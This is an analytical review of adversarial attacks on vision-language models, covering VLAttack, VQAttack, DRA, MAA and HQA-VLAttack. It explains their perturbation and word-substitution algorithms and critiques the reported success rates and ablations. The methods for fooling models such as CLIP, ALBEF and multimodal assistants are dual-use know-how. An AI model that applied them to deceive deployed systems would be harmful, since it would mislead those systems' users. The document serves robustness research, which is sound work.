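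The gap between VLAttack and Co-Attack on ViLT, 78.05% against 35.13%, overstates how much better VLAttack's perturbations are. VLAttack can try dozens of altered inputs and keep whichever works, while Co-Attack, as designed, produces a single altered pair. BSA is a fairer comparison because it also produces a single image and needs no feedback. It still beats Co-Attack in all 13 model-dataset combinations that Yin and colleagues tested, though by less than three points on OFA's VQAv2 version.

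The average gains in the paper's text don't match its table. In the text, VLAttack beats the best baseline by an average of 29.61 points on ViLT and 30.84 on OFA, but the table gives 26.15 and 25.21. The text's ViLT figure seems to have been calculated against a weaker baseline on NLVR2, where Co-Attack was the strongest.

The cross-search's contribution is harder to measure because Yin and colleagues show that ablation only as bar charts, but the table allows a rough estimate. If BSA and BERT-Attack failed independently of each other, trying one and then the other would succeed in about 71% of cases on ViLT's VQAv2 version, 41% on BLIP's and 59% on OFA's. VLAttack reaches 78%, 49% and 79%, so the cross-search would add about 7, 8 and 20 points. For BLIP on NLVR2, it would add less than two points. Inputs that resist one attack probably tend to resist the other, which would make the true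 contribution larger than these estimates.

Yin and colleagues replaced the cross-search with a simpler version that pairs one fixed altered image with each rewording. In their bar charts, this attack did better than one with no combined stage but worse than full VLAttack. They conclude that updating the image under the guidance of the text is necessary. Full VLAttack may also do better because its cross-search tries each rewording with two different images, which gives a short list of rewordings twice as many chances.

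They also varied the number of PGD steps before the first query. The success rate was highest with 5 steps and fell gradually as the number rose to 40. They still chose 20, because with fewer steps the attack moves to the text sooner and more of the successful attacks contain a changed word.

When the victim model takes only an image, VLAttack reduces to BSA. On OFA's captioning version, it cut CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, from 145.43 to 2.16. On two versions of CLIP fine-tuned to read house numbers, it succeeded in 84.98% of cases on the one with a convolutional image encoder but only 15.74% on the one with a vision transformer. Having the public model therefore doesn't guarantee success, even with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

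### What human raters thought of the answers

Yin and colleagues also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, judge the answers that the fine-tuned ViLT gave after the attack. The workers saw each answer with the original image and question. Three workers rated each case, and the majority decided the final rating.

| Rating | Older image attack (SSP) | VLAttack |
|---|---|---|
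| Definitely correct | 413 | 307 |
| Not sure | 58 | 56 |
| Definitely wrong | 179 | 287 |

The raters called 287 of the 650 answers (44%) definitely wrong, far below the automatic success rate of 78.05%. Yin and colleagues write that they sampled the 650 at random and don't mention leaving out failed attacks. If the sample covers all attacks, about 507 of the 650 should count as successes by the automatic measure. Even if every answer rated "wrong" or "not sure" were among those 507, the raters would have judged at least 164 of the supposed successes definitely correct.

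If they had sampled only successful attacks, the method would look worse. Nearly half of the attacks counted as successes would have produced correct answers, and about 34% of all attacks would have led to a definitely wrong one.

The scoring rule probably explains much of this. VQAv2 has ten human answers per question, but Yin and colleagues treated only the best-supported one as correct, so a change from "couch" to "sofa" would count as a successful attack. SSP's score is inflated too, dropping from 50.36% by the automatic measure to 28% by the human one, so the ranking of the two methods doesn't change.

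The human figure is also inexact, because nobody rated the victim model's answers to the clean images, and people might have rejected some of those too. Still, for VLAttack on this task, 44% is a better guide than 78% to how often a user would get a plainly wrong answer.

### VQAttack: the same parent, no queries

*VQAttack* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, AAAI 2024) covers only visual question answering and never queries the victim model. Its image step starts with a feature loss like BSA's, then adds a loss based on the correct answers. ChatGPT turns the question and each correct answer into a statement, the attacker masks the answer, and PGD changes the image so that the public model can no longer fill in the blank. At intervals, the attacker also replaces words in the question with candidates from BERT. The pixel budget and similarity threshold match VLAttack's, but the attacker may change more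 than one word.

When the surrogate was the pre-trained model from which the victim was fine-tuned, VQAttack succeeded in 79.00% of VQAv2 cases on ViLT without any feedback from the victim, close to VLAttack's 78.05%. But the two tests weren't equally hard. SSP and Co-Attack scored 11 and 15 points higher on ViLT in the VQAttack paper than in the VLAttack paper, perhaps because the VQAttack paper added random resizing and padding to all the methods. VQAttack might well have scored lower under the VLAttack paper's conditions.

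The later paper's more useful contribution is to measure how much using the victim's parent model helps the attack, by comparing the same attack run from each victim's parent and from four unrelated public models. The table gives the VQAv2 results.

| Victim fine-tuned from | Surrogate is the parent | Best other surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 79.00% | 21.80% (TCL) |
| ALBEF | 75.16% | 58.42% (TCL) |
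| TCL | 76.46% | 61.32% (ALBEF) |
| VLMo-Base | 75.04% | 47.48% (TCL) |
| VLMo-Large | 61.60% | 30.82% (VLMo-Base) |

When the attacker can't use the public model that the victim was fine-tuned from, attack success drops by about 15 to 17 points for ALBEF and TCL, which can substitute for each other, and by 57 points for ViLT, whose structure is unlike theirs. An owner who hides which public model they started from would therefore deprive the attacker of a large advantage, unless the attacker can work it out from the victim's behaviour.

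### Is VLAttack a query attack?

Liu and colleagues call VLAttack one of the most advanced query attacks and write that its cross-search "inevitably consumes numerous queries". They give no query count and leave VLAttack out of their experiments. They say query attacks in general use the victim's feedback to refine the perturbation.

VLAttack's image search takes every gradient from the public model, so that description doesn't fit it. The attacker uses the victim's answer only to decide whether to stop or try the next candidate. Query attacks with no related surrogate, by contrast, have to learn from the victim's answers which way to change the input. The word "numerous" is also hard to justify. About 100 queries is a generous upper limit for a typical VQAv2 question, while the original BERT-Attack needed well over twice as many on Yelp reviews, though those are much longer.

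The label still has some basis, because an attacker who got no answers back couldn't tell which of the dozens of pairs had worked and would have to pick one blindly. On BLIP, where VLAttack nearly doubles the success rate of BSA alone, using the answers to choose a pair may account for much of the gain. VLAttack is probably best described as a transfer attack from the victim's parent model, with a hard-label check on the results. Liu and colleagues could have included BSA in their comparison without making any queries. Han Liu and Fenglong Ma co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is not between rival groups.

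### Shared parts instead of a shared parent

Few papers appear to follow up directly on VLAttack's setting, and the systems Yin and colleagues attacked are based on models published in 2021 and 2022. Many newer systems join an image encoder to a large language model through an alignment module, a network that passes visual information from one to the other. *QAVA* (2025) targets the Q-Former, a widely used alignment module.

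QAVA is also designed to produce one altered image that leads to wrong answers whatever the question, whereas VLAttack's BSA computes each altered image with a particular question in the loss, so the image may not work when a user asks something else. An attacker who shares only the alignment module with the victim knows less about it than one who has the public model it was fine-tuned from, but more than one who has an unrelated surrogate.

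## DRA and MAA: varying the images used during optimisation

VLAttack avoids much of the transfer problem by starting from the victim's parent model. An attacker who doesn't know the parent has to craft images on an unrelated surrogate. DRA (2024) and MAA (2025) try to make those images transfer better by computing gradients on a wider variety of images. Both papers argue that an adversarial image usually fails to transfer because it overfits its surrogate.

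### How an adversarial image overfits

A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training examples that don't hold for new ones. In a transfer attack, the surrogate corresponds to the training examples and the victim to the new ones.

PGD is prone to overfitting because it moves every pixel value by the same amount, whatever the reason for the move. In the photograph of the woman mending a bicycle, some of the gradient reflects features most models would use, such as the edge of a wheel, and some reflects details specific to one network, such as where it divides the image into patches. If the attacker adds up the gradients from several variants of the image, the parts specific to one network tend to point in different directions and partly cancel. A pixel value whose gradient keeps changing sign then moves back and forth and ends up near where it started, while one with a steady gradient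 reaches the limit of the budget.

SGA already varies the image to some extent by resizing it, but every resized copy comes from the current altered image, which was produced using the surrogate's gradients. If that image has overfitted to a quirk of the surrogate, all five copies have the same problem. *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) therefore also uses the clean image, which doesn't depend on the surrogate.

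### How DRA works

The adversarial trajectory is the series of images v′₀, v′₁, …, v′_T that PGD passes through on its way to the finished image. At step i, the intersection region is the triangle whose corners are the clean image v, the previous altered image v′ᵢ₋₁ and the current one v′ᵢ. Each point in the triangle is a blend of the three:

e = β·v + γ·v′ᵢ₋₁ + η·v′ᵢ, with β + γ + η = 1

If a pixel's value is 100 in the clean image, 103 in the previous altered image and 104 in the current one, blending the three with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 gives 103.4.

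DRA takes its first PGD step as SGA does, because it needs two altered images to form a triangle. Each later step runs as follows.

1. Draw five random blends from the triangle.
2. Compute the surrogate's gradient at each blend and turn it into a trial step of the usual size.
3. Add each trial step to the current image, and keep the blend whose step makes that image least similar to the captions. This is the text-guided selection.
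4. Make five resized copies of the chosen blend, add up their gradients, and move the current image one step in the resulting direction.

The blends that the attack selects usually consist of more than 60% current image, 5–15% clean image and 5–25% previous image. SGA is equivalent to using 100% current image every time. The selection in step 3 works somewhat against the method's purpose, because it favours whichever blend does the most damage on the surrogate. Gao and colleagues' ablations don't compare this selection with choosing a blend at random.

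DRA also changes SGA's last caption step. Instead of comparing each caption only with the finished adversarial image, it uses all three corners of the last triangle:

t′ = argmax λ·J(v, t′) + μ·J(v′_T, t′) + ν·J(v′_T₋₁, t′), within the word budget

Here J grows as the image and caption become less similar. The weights λ, μ and ν are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the clean image has the most influence on the choice of word. With ALBEF as the surrogate, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.6 increased the success rate on CLIP-ViT from about 42% to 46%, while the split of the remaining weight between the two altered images hardly mattered. This fits Ren and colleagues' earlier finding that SGA transferred better from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT without its last step.

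### DRA's results

Gao and colleagues report their main results with a perturbation budget of 8/255, four times SGA's usual limit, but repeat the tests at 2/255 in their appendix. The table gives image-to-text success rates at rank 1 on Flickr30K.

| Surrogate → victim | SGA, 2/255 | DRA, 2/255 | SGA, 8/255 | DRA, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → TCL | 45.42% | 49.74% | 87.88% | 91.57% |
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 33.38% | 39.14% | 36.69% | 46.26% |
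| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 38.76% | 45.47% | 53.26% | 64.88% |
| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 13.40% | 12.51% | 22.42% | 27.84% |
| CLIP-ViT → TCL | 16.23% | 14.65% | 25.08% | 27.82% |
| CLIP-CNN → TCL | 14.91% | 14.33% | 18.02% | 21.60% |

The larger budget alone nearly doubles SGA's success rate from ALBEF to TCL, so DRA's 91.57% is weak evidence of how much better the method is. At 2/255, DRA beats SGA by two to seven points on most pairs of models. But from the CLIP models to ALBEF and TCL, it does slightly worse than SGA in three of the four cases and 0.8 points better in the other. From CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, changing a word without changing the image already succeeds in 9.59% of cases, so neither method's image changes add much. DRA does a little better in text-to-image retrieval, scoring 30.00% on that pair against SGA's 27.22%, but the two are level from CLIP-ViT to TCL. Gao and colleagues nevertheless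 describe DRA's transferability at this budget as "much better" than SGA's.

They also chose the number of blends and the caption weights by measuring transfer from ALBEF to the same three victims on the same dataset. A real attacker couldn't tune on the victim this way. The tuning probably had little effect on the results, because most neighbouring settings scored within about two points of the chosen one.

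It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the more varied images. Gao and colleagues removed each of DRA's two changes in turn. Losing the blends weakened the attack more on TCL, but losing the new caption step weakened it more on the CLIP models, where DRA's lead over SGA is largest. Image captioning isolates the image change, because the victim receives no text. Images computed on ALBEF lowered the CIDEr score of BLIP's captions from 133.3 to 91.4 with SGA and to 88.3 with DRA, so the blends lowered the score by only about three more points.

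As direct evidence of overfitting, Gao and colleagues measured the "information stored in weights", which tends to be lower in networks that generalise well. It fell and then rose sharply during the search for images from SGA, but stayed low for images from DRA. This supports their account only if a measure designed for trained networks also works for altered images, and they don't test this separately.

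They also asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen-VL to describe 100 altered images, computed on ALBEF with a budget of 16/255 and 500 steps. An attack succeeded if the description matched the original no better than 100 irrelevant texts did. DRA succeeded on 16, 22 and 15 images respectively, compared with 6, 18 and 6 for SGA.

### What the extra variety costs

At each step, DRA computes gradients for five resized images, as SGA does. Before that, it computes gradients for five blends and runs five more images forward to test the trial steps. This doubles the number of gradient computations per step from five to ten. In Gao and colleagues' timings, computing an adversarial image took 2.33 to 2.59 times as long as with SGA, and the whole attack, including the text, took 1.58 to 2.28 times as long.

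In Lu and colleagues' tests, SGA with a second round of changes, which doubles its computation, reached a 48.37% attack success rate from ALBEF to TCL. DRA reaches 49.74% on the same pair with slightly more computation than that. Most of DRA's advantage over standard SGA on this pair could therefore come from the extra computation rather than from where it computes the gradients.

### MAA: sliding a window over an enlarged image

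*MAA* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2025) starts from the weakness of image perturbations. Zhang and colleagues used three earlier attacks to compute adversarial examples on CLIP-ViT, and compared changing only the image with changing both image and text. Each cell in the table gives the image-only rate, then the rate for both. All results are for image-to-text retrieval on Flickr30K, and "CLIP-Large" is a larger CLIP model with a vision transformer.

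| Attack | CLIP-Large | CLIP-CNN | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack | 7.48% / 27.80% | 8.94% / 35.93% | 2.82% / 11.42% | 5.16% / 12.63% |
| SGA | 15.58% / 32.14% | 15.33% / 44.01% | 5.11% / 14.86% | 7.06% / 16.26% |
| VLAttack | 8.34% / 30.49% | 13.41% / 41.31% | 2.92% / 11.29% | 6.11% / 14.49% |

Adding the text change at least doubles the success rate in every case. Zhang, Bai and Huang conclude that the image side needs the most improvement, although they don't report the same comparison for MAA.

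They blame part of the problem on the fixed grid that networks use to divide an image. CLIP-ViT divides an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and processes each square as a unit. A perturbation can come to depend on where the borders between squares fall, so it may work less well on a model whose borders fall elsewhere.

MAA counters this with a resizing and sliding crop. The attacker enlarges the current altered image by a random factor between 1.25 and 2 in each dimension, then crops one area after another until the crops cover the whole image. In each area, the attacker takes one crop and then another shifted by a random distance smaller than a patch, before moving on to the neighbouring area. If the shift is five pixels, a detail that lay in the middle of a patch may now straddle two. Enlarging the image also makes each patch cover a smaller part of the scene.

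The loss compares every crop c with the clean image v at many layers of the image encoder, and also with the caption t. Let fₗ be the output of layer l:

L₁ = Σₗ Σ꜀ cos( fₗ(c), fₗ(v) )

L₂ = Σ꜀ cos( f_I(c), f_T(t) )

PGD minimises the sum of the two. L₁ resembles the block-wise loss in VLAttack. Zhang, Bai and Huang expect L₁ to help because early layers detect simple features, such as edges, that different models tend to share. For the text, MAA uses BERT-Attack and picks the replacement word that moves the caption furthest from the original caption and the clean image. It doesn't change the caption again after altering the image.

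### MAA's results

The tests used a pixel budget of 4/255, between the two budgets in Gao and colleagues' tables. These are image-to-text success rates on Flickr30K.

| Surrogate → victim | SGA | DRA | MAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-Large | 32.14% | 42.54% | 54.36% |
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 44.01% | 51.64% | 73.05% |
| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 14.86% | 30.28% | 31.80% |
| CLIP-ViT → TCL | 16.26% | 30.66% | 41.10% |
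| ALBEF → TCL | 64.17% | 74.24% | 75.87% |
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 38.65% | 38.93% | 39.14% |
| TCL → CLIP-ViT | 39.39% | 41.23% | 41.96% |

MAA makes a large difference when the surrogate is CLIP-ViT, especially if the victim is another CLIP model. When the surrogate is ALBEF or TCL, MAA beats DRA by less than three points on every victim. All three attacks are practically equal when the surrogate is ALBEF and the victim is CLIP-ViT.

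The DRA column may be unreliable. From CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, DRA scores higher here than it did in Gao and colleagues' tests with twice the pixel budget (30.28% against 27.84%). From ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, it scores slightly lower than it did with half the budget (38.93% against 39.14%). Zhang, Bai and Huang may have run DRA under quite different conditions. Their full results also list the same pair of white-box rates, 94.13% and 96.78%, for six different combinations of attack and surrogate, which looks like a copying error. The large gaps between CLIP models are probably real, but a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

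The ablations are more informative. In the table, CLIP-ViT is the surrogate, and the last row is BERT-Attack, which leaves the image unchanged.

| Version | CLIP-Large | ALBEF |
|---|---|---|
| Full MAA | 54.36% | 32.45% |
| Without the layer-by-layer loss | 45.02% | 27.63% |
| DIM in place of the enlarged crops | 42.12% | 27.22% |
| Sliding crops without enlargement | 42.58% | 22.94% |
| Enlargement without sliding crops | 26.50% | 12.41% |
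| Neither enlargement nor crops | 25.47% | 12.62% |
| Changed word only | 24.79% | 9.18% |

Against CLIP-Large, MAA without the sliding crops does barely better than changing a word. The layer-by-layer loss therefore adds almost nothing to transfer to that model by itself, though it adds about nine points when combined with the crops. DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image, didn't help Sep-Attack in Lu and colleagues' tests, but when it replaces the crops in MAA it gives more than half the improvement that they do.

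MAA also does better than DRA in image captioning, where changing a word can't help the attack. Images computed on ALBEF cut BLIP's CIDEr score from 131.43 to 84.03 with MAA and to 92.59 with DRA. MAA had very little effect on two open multimodal assistants, MiniGPT-4 and Llama 3.2. The average similarity between their answers for clean and altered images was 0.79 in one test and 0.82 in the other, compared with 0.41 and 0.44 for randomly mismatched answers. The other attacks' similarity scores were within 0.03 of MAA's.

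Zhang, Bai and Huang report no running times. They use 40 PGD steps, while SGA and DRA normally use ten. If each crop is the size of the original image, covering the enlarged version takes at least four crops, so the attack needs at least 160 gradient computations, compared with SGA's 50. They don't say whether the other attacks also used 40 steps in these tests, so extra computation may account for part of MAA's lead.

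### Methods that vary something else

VLP-attack uses gradients to change the words and the pixels at the same time. *Exploring Transferability of Multimodal Adversarial Samples for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) makes this possible by representing each word as a set of probabilities over the vocabulary, which can change in small steps. Its contrastive loss pushes the altered image and text away from several variants of the original pair and towards unrelated examples.

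SA-Attack gets its extra variety from transformed image blocks and edited captions, whereas DRA looks for it along the attack's own path.

CMI-Attack, introduced in *Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision-Language Pre-training Models through Collaborative Multimodal Interaction* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), mainly changes how the attacker picks words. It takes replacements from the nearest neighbours of the original word in GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings, and uses BERT only for words that GloVe lacks. It also collects image gradients while altering the captions and carries them into the image search as momentum.

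2S-GDA drops SGA's last caption step and searches more widely for a single replacement word. In *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026) try BERT's suggestions and dictionary synonyms for three influential words, then keep the most damaging substitution. For the image, they compute gradients on copies resized, cut into blocks, shuffled and rotated.

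Chen and colleagues also compared several ways of varying the images at 8/255, and their results for DRA are within about three points of Gao and colleagues'. SGA succeeded in 39.14% of image-to-text cases when transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, and DRA in 47.12%. SA-AET, a 2025 method from several of DRA's designers, reached 55.58%. SGA with block shuffling and rotation reached 63.68%, and the full 2S-GDA attack 74.85%. The methods ranked in the same order from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, where DRA scored 29.20% and SGA with shuffled blocks 49.64%.

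DRA's blends may be too alike. Every point in its triangle lies within the pixel budget of the clean image, so a person could hardly tell one blend from another. Block shuffling, which rearranges the whole picture, and MAA's crops both change the network's input much more than a blend does. But not all of Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Adding block shuffling to SA-AET raised its success rate on CLIP-ViT from 55.58% to 75.21%, but adding it to DRA left the rate almost unchanged, at 46.75%.

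## HQA-VLAttack: pushing matched pairs apart and unmatched pairs together

SGA, DRA and MAA all make an image less similar to its own captions, and differ mainly in which images they use to compute gradients. HQA-VLAttack also makes the image more similar to other images' captions. Like SGA, it uses a surrogate model and doesn't query the victim, and it keeps SGA's limits of 2/255 per pixel in the image and one word in the caption. "HQ" stands for "high quality", by which Liu and colleagues mean a higher attack success rate, not a less noticeable change.

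### The objection to SGA and DRA

Liu and colleagues measured the average similarity of image-text pairs after SGA and DRA attacks, with ALBEF as the surrogate. Both attacks lowered the similarity of matched pairs, as intended, but they also lowered the similarity of unmatched pairs. A retrieval model ranks captions by their similarity to the image, so if all the scores fall together, the correct caption may still come first.

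The photograph of the woman mending a bicycle shows how. The scores are again invented, and the clean ones are the same as before.

| Caption | Clean | Attack on matched pairs only | Attack on matched and unmatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman repairs a bicycle outside a shop (correct) | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| A man rides a bicycle along a canal | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Two women drink coffee at a pavement table | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
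| A boy throws a stone into a lake | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The attack on matched pairs lowers the correct caption's score by 0.10 but fails because the canal caption's score also drops, by 0.06. The other attack lowers the correct caption's score by only 0.07 but succeeds because the canal caption's score rises by 0.01.

SGA rarely fails on ALBEF itself, so the side effect does little harm there. It matters more on a victim model, where the correct caption's score falls less and a small drop in the other captions' scores can keep it ranked first.

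HQA-VLAttack's use of negative pairs wasn't entirely new. VLP-attack had already pushed altered pairs towards unrelated examples in 2023, though Liu and colleagues write that current methods neglect negative pairs.

### Choosing the word

HQA-VLAttack changes the caption first. BERT's predicted words fit the context but may include opposites, so Liu and colleagues choose replacements using counter-fitted word vectors instead. Ordinary word vectors place words with similar uses close together, including opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive". Counter-fitting moves synonyms closer together and opposites further apart.

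The search has three steps:

1. For each word in the caption, collect every word whose counter-fitted vector has a cosine similarity above 0.4 with it. If the word has no counter-fitted vector, take ten suggestions from BERT.
2. Make one new caption for each possible replacement, changing a single word each time.
3. Keep the caption that the surrogate finds least similar to the clean image.

Liu and colleagues' claim that this guarantees a replacement with the same meaning seems too strong. A cosine similarity of 0.4 is an angle of about 66 degrees, which allows words that are only loosely related. Counter-fitting also gives each word one vector, whatever the sentence. In "A train waits at a platform", "train" could be replaced with a synonym of "teach", a mistake BERT would be less likely to make because it uses the context. Step 3 then favours bad synonyms, since a word that no longer describes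 the picture usually lowers the image-text similarity most. Unlike VLAttack, HQA-VLAttack doesn't compare the whole reworded sentence with the original.

### A first image, weighted by layer

The attack on the image has two stages. The first moves the image away from its original, without using any captions. It starts from random noise within the pixel budget and then uses PGD to minimise

L₁ = Σₗ wₗ · (average over j of cos( aₗⱼ(v), aₗⱼ(v′) ))

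Here aₗⱼ is the j-th feature vector in layer l of the surrogate's image encoder. This resembles VLAttack's block-wise loss, but VLAttack gives every layer the same weight.

To see which layers matter, Liu and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the encoder's output changed. Skipping a later layer changed it more. Using these changes directly as weights would concentrate on the top layers, which could make the image overfit the surrogate, so they based the weights on the class token, a vector that a vision transformer carries through its layers to summarise the picture. The weight wₗ is the cosine similarity between the class token in layer l and the one in the top layer. The top layer therefore has a weight of 1, and the weights fall fairly gradually towards the lower layers.

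This definition assumes a transformer. The convolutional layers of CLIP-CNN have no class token, and the main text doesn't explain how the weights work when CLIP-CNN is the surrogate.

### The contrastive step

The second stage starts from the image produced by the first and brings in the captions. Let P be the set of captions that match the image, in both their original and altered versions, and N the altered captions of the other images in the batch. As in SGA, g(v′, s) is the altered image resized by a factor s, with the same five sizes. The loss is

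L₂ = Σₛ [ λ · Σ cos( f_T(t), f_I(g(v′, s)) ) over t in P + Σ cos( f_T(t), f_I(g(v′, s)) ) over t in N ]

with λ = −10. The attacker maximises L₂. Because λ is negative, a matching caption whose similarity rises by 0.01 lowers the bracket by 0.10, while an unmatched caption with the same rise adds 0.01. Raising the loss thus pushes the image away from its own captions and pulls it towards the others. Liu and colleagues write only that PGD "optimizes" this loss, but minimising it with λ = −10 would do the reverse and improve the match.

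Setting λ to 10 makes sense because unmatched captions outnumber matched ones. If each of the 16 images in a batch has five captions, P contains ten texts (five altered and five original) and N contains 75, five from each of the other 15 images. With equal weights, the unmatched captions would dominate the loss. Multiplying the matched ones by ten gives them a combined weight of 100, against 75 for the unmatched ones.

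The same arithmetic suggests why the negatives might help. Any caption's embedding is the average of all caption embeddings plus a remainder specific to that caption. Moving the image embedding along the average changes every caption's score by about the same amount, so it barely affects the ranking. SGA's loss has no term that discourages this movement. In HQA-VLAttack, the average enters the loss with a weight of −100 from the matched captions and +75 from the unmatched ones, so three-quarters of it cancels. More of the allowed pixel change can then go into lowering the correct captions relative to the rest. This is an interpretation of the formula that Liu and colleagues did not test.

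The attack pulls the image towards the average direction of the 75 negatives rather than towards a particular wrong caption, so any of the thousands of captions in the gallery may be ranked above the correct one.

The attacker needs unmatched captions. In these tests they come from the same benchmark as the victim's gallery, so the attack pulls the image towards some of the sentences that the victim will rank. Captions from elsewhere may work as well, but the main experiments don't test them.

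### Retrieval results

The table gives success rates at rank 1 on Flickr30K. The SGA and DRA figures match those in the original papers to two decimal places, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them and didn't rerun the attacks.

| Surrogate → victim | SGA, image-to-text | DRA, image-to-text | HQA-VLAttack, image-to-text | DRA, text-to-image | HQA-VLAttack, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
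| ALBEF → TCL | 45.42% | 49.74% | 73.02% | 58.83% | 77.60% |
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 33.38% | 39.14% | 52.15% | 48.39% | 62.05% |
| ALBEF → CLIP-CNN | 34.93% | 41.38% | 59.64% | 51.66% | 65.59% |
| TCL → ALBEF | 48.91% | 51.09% | 62.88% | 61.79% | 71.70% |
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 38.76% | 45.47% | 74.07% | 50.74% | 77.19% |
| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 13.40% | 12.51% | 25.13% | 30.00% | 41.98% |
| CLIP-ViT → TCL | 16.23% | 14.65% | 24.66% | 30.62% | 44.00% |

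HQA-VLAttack beats both older attacks on all 12 combinations of surrogate and victim. In image-to-text retrieval, its lead over the better of the two ranges from about 7 points (CLIP-CNN to TCL) to 29 (CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN). These gaps are much larger than the two or three points that separate some earlier methods, so they are unlikely to be noise. However, the tests used a single random seed and have no error bars.

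Transferring attacks from CLIP to the fused models remains difficult. HQA-VLAttack's success rate from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF is twice DRA's, but about three in four attacks still fail. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 12.62 points for this pair, but they measure it against DRA, which did slightly worse than SGA there, so the gain over SGA is slightly smaller.

Every method has higher success rates on MSCOCO. HQA-VLAttack succeeds in 85.69% of image-to-text cases from ALBEF to TCL, compared with 60.69% for DRA, and in 56.05% from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, compared with 35.96% for DRA. The MSCOCO table seems to contain a copying error, because DRA's text-to-image rates from TCL to the two CLIP models, 63.99% and 65.70%, match SGA's exactly. HQA-VLAttack's rates on those pairs are more than ten points higher, so the error probably doesn't affect the ranking.

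### What the ablations isolate

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time, with ALBEF as the surrogate and TCL as the victim. They tried four reduced versions:

- one that takes all its replacement words from BERT;
- one that gives every layer a weight of 1;
- one that skips the first image stage;
- one that skips the contrastive stage.

Each version did worse than the full attack. The results appear only in a chart, so it is hard to say how much each part contributes.

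None of the four versions tests the central idea, the pull towards unmatched captions, by itself. Skipping the contrastive stage removes both that pull and the push away from matched captions, and an image attack without that push would obviously be weaker than SGA's. An informative comparison would keep the matched captions and drop only the unmatched ones.

The batch-size test comes closer to isolating the effect of the negatives, because a larger batch adds negatives without adding matched captions. Liu and colleagues found that larger batches raised the success rate noticeably, and they chose a batch size of 16 to balance success rate against computation. The negatives therefore appear to help, as one would expect from the objection to SGA and DRA, but the test doesn't show how much of HQA-VLAttack's 23-point lead over DRA on TCL comes from them.

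The number of PGD steps may account for part of the lead. The settings list ten steps, as in SGA, but it is unclear from the main text whether the two image stages share them or run ten each. If they run ten each, HQA-VLAttack would take twice as many steps as the attacks it is compared with.

### A larger choice of words

Liu and colleagues say that they adopted SGA's settings to make the comparison fair. The budgets do match, but HQA-VLAttack can choose from more replacement words. SGA's BERT-Attack picks one influential word and tries ten replacements, while HQA-VLAttack tries replacements for every word, with no limit on the number of synonyms. For a ten-word caption with ten candidates per word, HQA-VLAttack would search 100 captions and SGA would search ten.

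In the ablation, HQA-VLAttack does better when it takes replacement words from counter-fitted vectors than from BERT's suggestions. This is surprising, because restricting replacements to true synonyms excludes words that contradict the picture, which should weaken the attack. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to semantic consistency, but it seems at least as likely that the counter-fitted vectors help by giving a longer and looser list of candidates. More candidates make it easier to find a damaging one, whatever the quality of the synonyms.

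Transfer from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT offers some indirect support for this. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the changed word accounted for most of SGA's success on this pair. Even with twice the pixel budget, SGA, DRA and MAA all scored only about 39% in Zhang, Bai and Huang's tests. HQA-VLAttack scores 52.15%, and it is the only one of the four that searches so many words. A fair test would give SGA the same candidate words or report HQA-VLAttack's rate when it changes only the caption, but the main tables include neither result.

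### Captioning and visual grounding

The word search has no effect on image captioning, because the victim model receives only an image. Liu and colleagues computed adversarial versions of 10,000 MSCOCO images to attack retrieval on ALBEF, then had BLIP caption them. They also attacked a version of ALBEF fine-tuned for visual grounding, the task of finding the image region that a phrase describes. The grounding columns give its accuracy on the three standard subsets of RefCOCO+, a collection of phrases that each refer to one object in a photograph. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack throughout the table.

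| Attack | Captioning, CIDEr | Captioning, BLEU-4 | Grounding, validation | Grounding, test A | Grounding, test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.3 | 39.7 | 58.46 | 65.89 | 46.25 |
| Co-Attack | 125.5 | 37.4 | 54.26 | 61.80 | 43.81 |
| SGA | 116.0 | 34.8 | 53.55 | 61.19 | 43.71 |
| DRA | 115.9 | 34.8 | 53.88 | 61.18 | 43.38 |
| HQA-VLAttack | 104.6 | 31.8 | 46.48 | 54.31 | 36.90 |

BLEU-4 and CIDEr both measure how closely the captions match ones written by people. HQA-VLAttack lowers CIDEr by 28.7 points, compared with about 17 for SGA and DRA. Its image changes are therefore stronger, and the word search can't be the only reason for its lead in retrieval. But BLIP still keeps 78% of its clean score, so many of its captions must still be reasonable descriptions.

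SGA and DRA score almost the same in captioning, at 116.0 and 115.9. With a pixel budget of 2/255, DRA's more varied images seem to give no advantage when the victim model receives no text. Gao and colleagues reported larger drops for both methods, probably because they used a budget of 8/255.

HQA-VLAttack lowers grounding accuracy by 9 to 12 points, and none of the other attacks lowers it by more than five. The grounding test is less demanding than the captioning test because the surrogate is closely related to the victim (both are versions of ALBEF), much as in VLAttack's setting. The attack also changes the text, and replacing one word in a short phrase such as "man in red shirt" may make it describe someone else.

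### The missing competitors

Liu and colleagues don't include VLAttack among their baselines, although their conference slides list it with SGA and DRA as an existing black-box method. They don't explain the omission, but VLAttack relies on the victim model's answers, which would make a direct comparison with transfer attacks uneven.

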